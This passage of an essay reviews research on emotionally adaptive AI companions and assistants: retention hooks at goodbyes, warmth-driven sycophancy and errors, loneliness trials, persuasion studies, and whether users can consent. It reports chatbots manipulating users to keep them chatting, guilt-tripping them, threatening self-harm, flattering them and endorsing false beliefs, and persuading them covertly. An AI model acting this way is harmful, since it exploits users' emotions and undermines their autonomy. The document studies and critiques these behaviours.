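Part of that gain comes from the choice of control. Anyone who wanted to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had to write back, while the control, a friendly farewell, gave people nothing to answer. A fairer control might have ended with an ordinary question.

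Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick reply and left. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, which would weaken a company's defence that people stayed because they were having fun.

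Guilt didn't explain the results either, but this was a weak test of guilt. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and the researchers had doubted that anyone would feel very guilty about leaving a near stranger.

The team then read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied. They coded 75.4% of these people as restating that they were leaving and 42.8% as being polite about it. Some stayed polite even after Jessie described grabbing them by the arm, and one suggested talking again after 8 p.m. Much of what the researchers counted as engagement was therefore people trying to leave without being rude.

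In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but barely changed enjoyment. Some people spend months with a companion, so the length of a relationship may still matter.

### What clinging costs the company

The last experiment tested whether such replies put people off. The team showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked whether they would stop using it. After a neutral goodbye, the average answer was 46 out of 100. It rose to 74 when the companion grabbed the user, 70 when it claimed to need her and 60 when it demanded an answer. The curiosity hook scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. It also did not make people significantly more inclined to warn others about the app or to want the company sued.

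De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a companion uses a hook, but his own results are less clear-cut. Participants rated the hook, like the other four tactics, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. They apparently noticed some manipulation but did not hold it against the company. The neutral goodbye in this experiment was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the hook look better by comparison.

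The tactics that benefit a company therefore depend on what its system adapts to achieve. A company that wanted longer sessions could use any of the five. One that wanted to reduce churn, as EA's researchers did in their matchmaking work, would have a purely commercial reason to drop the pleading and grabbing, which people find most offensive, and keep the hook, which delays them most.

ChatGPT, a general assistant, has also used hooks. TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business* reported that OpenAI updated ChatGPT in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". TechRadar linked the change to a backlash from users, so people may well object to hooks after seeing enough of them. In May, OpenAI released a new default model that avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios'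 *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

### Leaving after months together

For longer relationships, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. When a man complained to ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

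In the worst case, a woman tried to break up with a character on Character.ai, and he replied that he would kill himself if she left. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat scared her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had created the character, basing him on a mentally ill man from a book the woman didn't know.

These participants often felt responsible for their companions. One woman kept swearing that she loved hers because he kept asking whether she really did. The absence of guilt among people who had just met Jessie therefore may not extend to people with established companions. But Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common such episodes are.

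Clinging may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary attentiveness. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations to see how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. The transcript often won't show whether a question is what a grieving person needs or mainly keeps her typing.

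A companion app can also do harm without trying to stop people leaving. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.ai in 25 scenarios with simulated users and judged 35.7% of its replies harmful. Harm was most frequent when the companion responded supportively to someone with a harmful belief or a risky intention.

### Where the clinging comes from

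Chen and Hiniker describe companions as "designed to hold onto users tightly". Their interviews and the Harvard audit can't establish that this was deliberate, because they show what the apps did, not what anyone at the companies intended. De Freitas and his colleagues suggest several possible causes. A developer may have asked for such replies in a prompt, training may have favoured replies that kept people talking, or the replies may have been an unplanned side effect of fine-tuning. A language model could also be imitating the many needy lovers in human writing.

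A prompt can change how a model tries to influence people. *CogManip* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 goals such as steering the user towards an option, prolonging the dialogue or making the user more dependent. The instructions substantially changed DeepSeek's mix of manipulative tactics. Across the tests, such goals seemed to push models towards more covert emotional control, while instructions to respect the user's autonomy tended to reduce the most serious manipulation. These results don't show what instructions companion companies actually write.

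Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends designing them to let conversations end naturally and not to express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

Character.ai, one of the apps in the audit, is about to get a new owner. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its apps, brand and AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The 26.5% figure is weak evidence of how the new owner will run the apps.

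### Do newer models still do it?

Several benchmarks include tests for attempts to retain users, though they mostly cover general models and do not focus on goodbyes. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models that are now old and found what it calls user retention in 97% of conversations with Meta's Llama 3 70B.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests chatbots with 368 prompts based on Reddit posts by people who had grown close to one. In one prompt, the user tells the model that it is the only one who truly understands her. Another model judged the replies of four systems from mid-2025. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Google's Gemma-3 most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. But the benchmark counts follow-up questions as retention when they keep a conversation going beyond what the user needs to know. A caring friend would ask many of the same questions,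 so a high score is much weaker evidence of pressure than a plea to stay when the user tries to leave.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) still uses the measure, but with three AI judges instead of one. The three judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.6% of cases. This makes the ratings look less arbitrary but doesn't settle whether a follow-up question should count.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has the most recent results, tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, some taken from real chats and others rewritten from them. It checked the replies for nine kinds of undesirable behaviour, including the "engagement hook", which is any tactic that prolongs the chat, encourages return visits or fosters dependence beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, the lowest rate of any model, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. The open-weight DeepSeek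 and Qwen models failed around 60%.

These rates cover all nine behaviours. The models most often failed by not disclosing that they were AIs, offering themselves in place of human relationships, and flattering users; hooks were not among the top three. The rates also overstate how often these behaviours occur in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues selected messages likely to provoke them. However, the models did worse in longer conversations.

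We can't infer much from Grok's good score about how Ani, its companion character, would respond to a goodbye. The benchmark tests how a model answers ordinary messages, and its rules are defaults that an informed adult can override by asking for role-play. It doesn't test Ani's written personality or the rewards xAI built around her, such as her affection score and streaks.

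## What does an emotionally adapted tone do to people?

A companion's reply to a goodbye can keep someone chatting for an extra minute or so. Over weeks of use, a sympathetic tone could have larger effects, such as comforting lonely people or making them trust bad advice. Researchers have run large experiments on these questions, but nearly all tested chatbots that were warm, flattering or persuasive the whole time, not ones whose tone changed with the user's mood.

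An assistant that is warm to everyone responds with the same sympathy to a question about train times as to one about a biopsy, while an adaptive one reserves its sympathy for the biopsy. To isolate the effect of adapting, researchers would have to compare an adaptive assistant with one that is just as warm on average but doesn't adjust to how users feel. None of the studies cited here made that comparison, and even their "neutral" groups probably got a little adaptation, since most chatbots sympathise with upset users anyway. Similarly, few trials of adaptive games compared adapting to emotion with adapting to performance.

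### Warm models make more mistakes

The main evidence on accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer, with more empathy and reassurance but the same facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the warm and original versions the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

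On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. That is a large change, because the originals got only 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. (The paper's abstract puts the rise at 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes the worse cases.)

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested versions of each question that included a sentence about the user's feelings or attitude, a wrong answer the user believed, or both.

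| Added to the question | Extra wrong answers from the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user looks up to the model | 5.2 |
| The user believes a wrong answer | 11.0 |
| The user believes a wrong answer and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

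Training had fixed how warm each model was in this experiment, so only the user's mood varied. The results therefore can't show how an adaptive assistant would behave, but they give a reason to worry. An assistant that became warm only with sad users would avoid the extra errors with everyone else, but it would still be warm in the conversations where warmth added the most errors.

All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on curt, unemotional replies, and these "cold" versions were about as accurate as the originals or better. One possible explanation for the warm models' lower accuracy is that models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind.

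Developers can also ask for warmth in the system prompt, which is much easier to change between conversations than trained behavior. Prompting for warmth led to smaller and less consistent losses than training for it, though one model still did up to 14 points worse when the user held a wrong belief.

Some evidence suggests that better training examples would help. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into producing harmful material. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such weakening, but they used a different test. Cheung and Yang lessened the problem by rewriting the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming them down. Perhaps a model trained on warmth only in pleasant, agreeable exchanges learns to associate warmth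 with agreeableness.

The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained date from 2024, and no study cited here repeats their test on current models. The researchers also measured only the models' answers, so users might spot many of the mistakes.

### Agreement matters more than tone

People increasingly ask chatbots whether they treated someone badly, and a wrong answer to that is much harder to check than one about the shape of the Earth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

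In the most realistic of their three experiments on people, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a sycophantic version, which endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that did not. The people with the sycophantic version came away feeling about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a conflict they had read about. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

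These figures probably overstate the effect of flattery alone. The study compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of people's behaviour, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral chatbot, and found that people often took neutral replies as agreement anyway. In a 2025 preprint of the study, they said they had asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so some of the people who became more convinced they were in the right may have been correct.

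Another of the experiments tested tone separately from content. Its 804 participants read replies that sounded either warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and in each style some replies endorsed the person's behaviour and others did not. Endorsement made a significant difference to how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but style did not.

This fits the results on warm models. Warmth seems to do harm through the agreement that tends to come with it, and a gentle tone looks fairly harmless if the advice stays the same. Gentle criticism worked about as well as blunt criticism in this experiment, so a chatbot that kindly tells someone she owes her sister an apology has not obviously let her down. So it matters a lot whether OpenAI is right that a company can train warmth and sycophancy independently. If it is, an assistant could soften its tone for an upset user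 without telling her what she wants to hear.

Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A company that trains its models on users' ratings, or judges them by how many users return, will therefore tend to get more sycophancy unless it takes steps to prevent it.

Most models in these experiments were from GPT-4o's generation. Flattery was still a common failure in the EUDAIMONIA tests of newer models, but none of the studies cited here uses a current model to repeat the experiments on people.

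### Less lonely after a chat

Sympathy also does people some good. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to a companion, both in a single session and over a longer period. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one set of results in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

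De Freitas and his colleagues built their own companion and compared it with an assistant that showed no empathy, to test whether feeling heard explained the relief. Showing empathy means responding to what someone feels, so this experiment comes closer to testing adaptation than most of the others. But a companion is also generally friendlier and chattier than an assistant, so it is hard to tell how much of the relief came from its responses to people's moods.

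A comparison with a stranger is also not very demanding. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the peers had met briefly in person first and the companion may not have remembered earlier chats. Still, unlike a companion, a peer can become a friend or introduce someone to other people.

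### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Longer trials have found much less benefit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more responsive and expressive.

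By the end of the trial, people were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, had caused either change.

The result that attracted the most attention was that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and lonely people may have had more reason to continue. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose life got worse during the month could have become both lonelier and keener to chat.

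The evidence on the voices' effects is stronger because the voices were assigned at random. After adjusting for time spent, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and 0.07 to 0.11 points on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

Adjusting for time spent is questionable, though. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If the engaging voice kept people talking longer, and talking longer made them more dependent, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the team was looking for.

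Of the three versions, the engaging voice was probably the most like an assistant that adapts to mood. It did not clearly make people more dependent, and those who were most dependent early in the trial ended up less dependent if they used this voice than if they used text. But the text chatbot also showed empathy, which classification software found in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. The software also classified 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% for text, although some of this may be due to the voice system cutting people off before they had finished speaking.

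### Liking it less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that controlled friendliness much more precisely. It used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The vector could make the model cold and formal, or make it joke, claim experiences of its own and show a personal interest in the user. The team made five versions, from very cold to very friendly, and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

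At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never rated the friendly versions significantly more helpful.

Users of the friendly versions did become more attached to them. Averaged over the month, they felt 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and 10 points more understood. The sadness grew over time even as the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people go on wanting something that they like less and less. The comparison may be a bit strong, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to be sorry when something ends.

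Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, so a company wouldn't need to make its model gushing to have this effect. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about a quarter of the way from the trial's unaltered model to its friendliest version.

Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health. This is compatible with the earlier finding that companions relieve loneliness. Relief that lasts an hour would show up in a test right after a chat, but might not show up in one at the end of the four weeks. The participants were also a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably weren't lonely, so the average could miss a benefit to those who were.

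Each person's chatbot kept the same friendliness setting throughout, so this trial didn't test adaptation either. But it did vary what people talked about, and those who discussed emotional and personal matters came to rely on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics. The difference between the friendly and cold versions was only 2.7 points. An assistant that responds to moods would do most of its adapting in emotional conversations, where people in this trial came to rely on the chatbot more, whatever its tone.

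Both trials used models from 2024 (Kirk and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1), and no study cited here repeats them with a current model. Four weeks is also short compared with the months or years some people spend with a companion.

### How much of persuasion is emotional?

The persuasion experiments include more recent models and show that AI can be very good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with human persuaders over nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with a debater moved people 8.3 points towards the debater's side on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further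 than the debaters did.

AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers, which is a benefit if the cause is good. People who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21p more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral chat. Those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than the neutral group.

The evidence suggests that the models won mainly by supplying more information, more than by being patient and sympathetic. They wrote 294 words per message on average, with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points, but their sense that it understood them fell by only 7. Human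 persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

None of this rules out a role for emotion, because Hackenburg and colleagues never randomly varied how sympathetic the models were. Emotion might also matter more for what people do than for what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues note from earlier work that filling a conversation with information is less effective at producing action than at changing attitudes. Even so, their own fundraising model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, and it outperformed professional fundraisers.

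Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect. Facts seem to meet this standard better than emotional pressure does, but the people in these conversations were not very good at inspecting the reasons they were given. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and they were hardly any more likely to think a persuader had made things up when it had.

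Tailoring a message to its reader may add less than one would expect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised messages nor a conversation with AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), however, found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from it. Neither study tested the effect of responding to how a person feels at the moment, which is different from customising a political message to the kind of person who will read it.

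### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Most of these effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the professionals had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later.

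The people in those experiments also knew they were in some kind of argument, and were paid to stay in it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Some of the ordinary chatbot's users then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

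Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that there is no sign in the real world of the persuasive power AI has shown in studies. This is reassuring for politics. It also counts against the idea that influence is strongest when people don't notice it, although the two conditions differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise a subject that most probably don't bring up often.

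That limit would matter much less for a companion. Someone unhappy in her marriage may bring it up herself most evenings. If the companion is a little more sympathetic when she complains about her husband than when she defends him, it will have far more chances to influence her than a chatbot that depends on users mentioning economic policy. None of these experiments tested that kind of influence, which could arise just from a tone that follows her mood.

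## Can a user consent to this as a player does?

A user might not mind a companion whose tone follows her moods, and might have agreed to it. Consent can make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) gives two examples: a guest may take home an ornament if his host has given it to him, and a surgeon may perform a risky operation if the patient has chosen it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is widely thought to undermine consent, so a companion couldn't make its influence acceptable by charming its user into agreeing.

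A horror game can secretly steer a player's fear and still have his consent. He chose a game that was meant to frighten him, he knows the monster isn't real, and he can stop at any time. He will probably be much the same person afterwards. He hasn't approved each shock, just as a surgical patient doesn't approve each cut, but he knows enough about the experience to decide whether he wants it.

These conditions hold to different degrees for a companion used for role-play, a companion presented as a real relationship, and a general assistant.

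### Choosing to be moved

A user who picks a jealous vampire from a list of characters makes a choice much like the horror player's. But her choice covers less than it seems to, because a language model improvises the character's lines. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion turned every topic into something sexual, and that it continued even after she complained and argued with it.

Someone who signs up for an AI friend or partner has chosen affection, but she hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company use it to keep her on the app.

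People who use an assistant may never choose an emotional experience. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum about AI partners. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of using AI for something else, while 6.5% described deliberately looking for a companion. Far more posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system (36.7%) than one with Replika (1.6%). These figures can't show what is typical, because Replika's users have their own forum and most posts apparently didn't say how the relationship began.

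One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed used Claude and Gemini, both general assistants. The AI wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and ended it by thanking "my human partner". She asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Someone who starts a horror game knows beforehand what kind of experience to expect, but she was asked to agree to this while using a general assistant.

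### Invented and real objects

Readers pity Anna Karenina although they know that she never existed. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pity as deeply puzzling. For consent, how readers act on the feeling matters more. They don't try to save Anna from the train, and the encyclopedia's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* points out that people behave very differently towards fictional characters and real people.

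A game can stir up feelings freely mainly because the player's dread is about a monster and mostly affects what he does in the game. An assistant's user has feelings about her health, her sister or her marriage. If a soothing reply makes her less worried about a lump, she may put off ringing the doctor. Knowing that she is talking to software won't prevent this, because the lump she is worried about is real.

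Role-play is the use of a companion that most resembles playing a game. In *The Real Her?* (2025), young adults described writing stories with a companion to bring out real emotions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) helps to show where the similarity ends by distinguishing between pretending that a game character has an attitude towards the player's character and pretending that it has one towards the player. A vampire who begs a user's heroine to stay is pleading with a fictional character, but a companion that tells its user it missed her is talking about the user herself, and any guilt she feels is real.

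The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that all conversation with chatbots is a kind of make-believe, in which people treat the program as a fictional character who can speak. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that a chatbot would then differ from a calculator only in being a better prop. But even if Mallory is right, only the speaker is fictional, and a user who complains to it about a husband is still talking about a real person.

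Some users don't treat the speaker as fictional either, and companies can encourage this. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), Replika's maker describes the chatbot in ways that imply sentience, but states on another page of its website that it "is not a sentient being". One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me".

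Others know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway. A user quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues regularly asks their companion about its code, and finds that this "keeps me grounded" while making the feelings stronger. A Character.ai user in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found the same knowledge painful because the character kept claiming to be real. Make-believe may also be hardest to sustain when people are most upset, a worry that *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) raises about chatbots that imitate the dead.

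A conversation with an assistant can become fiction without anyone saying so. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines the case of a man called Brooks, for whom ChatGPT played a character named Lawrence. Their conversations followed familiar science fiction plots, but Brooks believed what Lawrence told him. When he finally challenged the chatbot, it agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated", which someone playing a horror game knows before starting.

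### Stopping, and what remains

A player who has had enough of a game's monster can escape it by quitting. Companion users can close the app too, but some apps show messages pleading with them to stay, and some send notifications after they leave. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study had a Character.ai companion, and when she visited her human boyfriend's city, her phone showed notifications from the character asking why she was with someone else. Another participant wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid, but its moving, lifelike faces drew him back.

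The company can also end or change the relationship against the user's wishes. About 17% of the discussion that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied was about coping with model updates and loss, which some people described as a bereavement.

A user can easily close an assistant, but usually can't refuse its emotional adaptation and keep its other functions. Someone who relies on it for work, such as making spreadsheets, also has to accept whatever sympathy it expresses.

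The player's consent is also easier to accept because games seem to change people little. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) reports that recent meta-analyses suggest no clear link between violent games and real violence. For companions, the evidence is mixed. Of the Reddit posts, 25.4% described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm, but 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency. People who feel harmed by an AI partner are probably less likely to post in a forum that celebrates AI partners.

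For an assistant, this condition fails almost by definition, because people ask for advice when they want it to change something, such as their decision about whether to apologise. People ask companions for advice too. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that if you bring her companion a problem with your boyfriend, "he's going to tell you that you're right". If that affects whether she stays with her boyfriend, then by agreeing to a comforting chat she agreed to much more than it seemed.

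### Facebook's altered feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that for a week in January 2012, Facebook filtered the News Feeds of 689,003 people by emotional content, without telling them. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, each positive post by a friend had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time they loaded their News Feed. For others, the same happened to negative posts. Comparison groups had posts left out at random.

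People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood, since people may write less cheerfully to match their friends without feeling any worse.

Publication caused an enormous outcry. The two main complaints, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, were that nobody had consented beyond accepting Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had reviewed the ethics. Kramer and his colleagues had written that accepting the company's data policy counted as informed consent. But Facebook did not change that policy to allow research until four months after the experiment, according to Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback*. In an *Editorial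 Expression of Concern*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on research, but was concerned that people may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

The experiment had defenders. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School told *Discover* that a university ethics board would probably have approved it. Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, argued that attacking one of the few companies that publish such work would only encourage it to hide its results. That is a fair point about incentives, but Yarkoni also withdrew an earlier claim that most people realise companies manipulate what they see online, calling it "very clearly wrong".

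That admission matters more for consent than the size of the effect. People buy a horror game to be frightened, but Facebook's users thought they were catching up with their friends. The posts Facebook hid were about real engagements and illnesses, even if users could still find them on their friends' pages. An effect of one word in a thousand hardly harms anyone, so much of the anger must have been about something else.

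### Does disclosure repair consent?

A company could try to fix this by telling people what its system does. Telling them only that it is an AI achieves very little, because they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted the views of people who saw no label by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and of people who saw a prominent AI label by 13.1. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it was to conceal its aim. Seeing these halved the chatbot's influence to 6.3 points but didn't remove it.

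Flattery seems harder to discount. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a constant warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Compared with people who saw no warning, they trusted the chatbot less but felt just as understood. They were also about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more inclined to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, and the warning was vaguer than a copy of the chatbot's instructions. Still, Ibrahim and her colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to doubt a claim about the world than a flattering view of themselves.

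*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of hidden emotional adaptation. In the study, 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot about opinions they held, twice before learning about the sensors in the headset and twice afterwards. In one conversation of each pair, the chatbot received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone.

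When people didn't know that the chatbot could use their sensor readings, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without. Once they knew, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant. But people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of all conversations with the readings and 26% of those without, and there was no clear sign that knowing about the sensors made a difference. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

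This experiment was small, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change in ratings. The version with readings also had extra instructions and asked fewer questions, so its advantage may have had little to do with participants' pulses.

People can also fail to spot an influence they have been warned about. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books. Even when given a warning and labels, only 35.1% of them correctly identified which products the chatbot had promoted.

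None of this proves that informed people cannot consent. A player who has read about a monster still jumps when it appears, and enjoys it. Influence that still works after people are told about it is a problem when they don't want it, and few people who ask whether they treated a sister badly want an answer chosen to flatter them. They need a way to refuse the influence as well as a warning about it. Wei and colleagues recommend a mode that stops using the signals but keeps the rest of the service, which would do more for consent than a warning banner.

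The timing of disclosure matters too. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, then revealed the hidden goal it had pursued in each conversation. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues propose explanations that users can call up when they want them. That would suit people who enjoy the illusion, as long as they know from the start that there is an explanation to look up, because finding out a month later doesn't help someone who would have refused.

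Badly timed reminders might even do harm. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that telling an isolated person that her main source of support isn't human could make her feel more alone. They infer this from related research and call for direct tests.

### Games are not so innocent

The horror game is a favorable example of its industry. Live-service games, which companies keep updating to keep selling, constantly breach their own magic circle. Melhart and colleagues cite *Fortnite* and *Apex Legends*, whose shops sell virtual currency for upgrades and battle passes. They also note that game companies collect and infer a wide range of data, often without players' knowledge.

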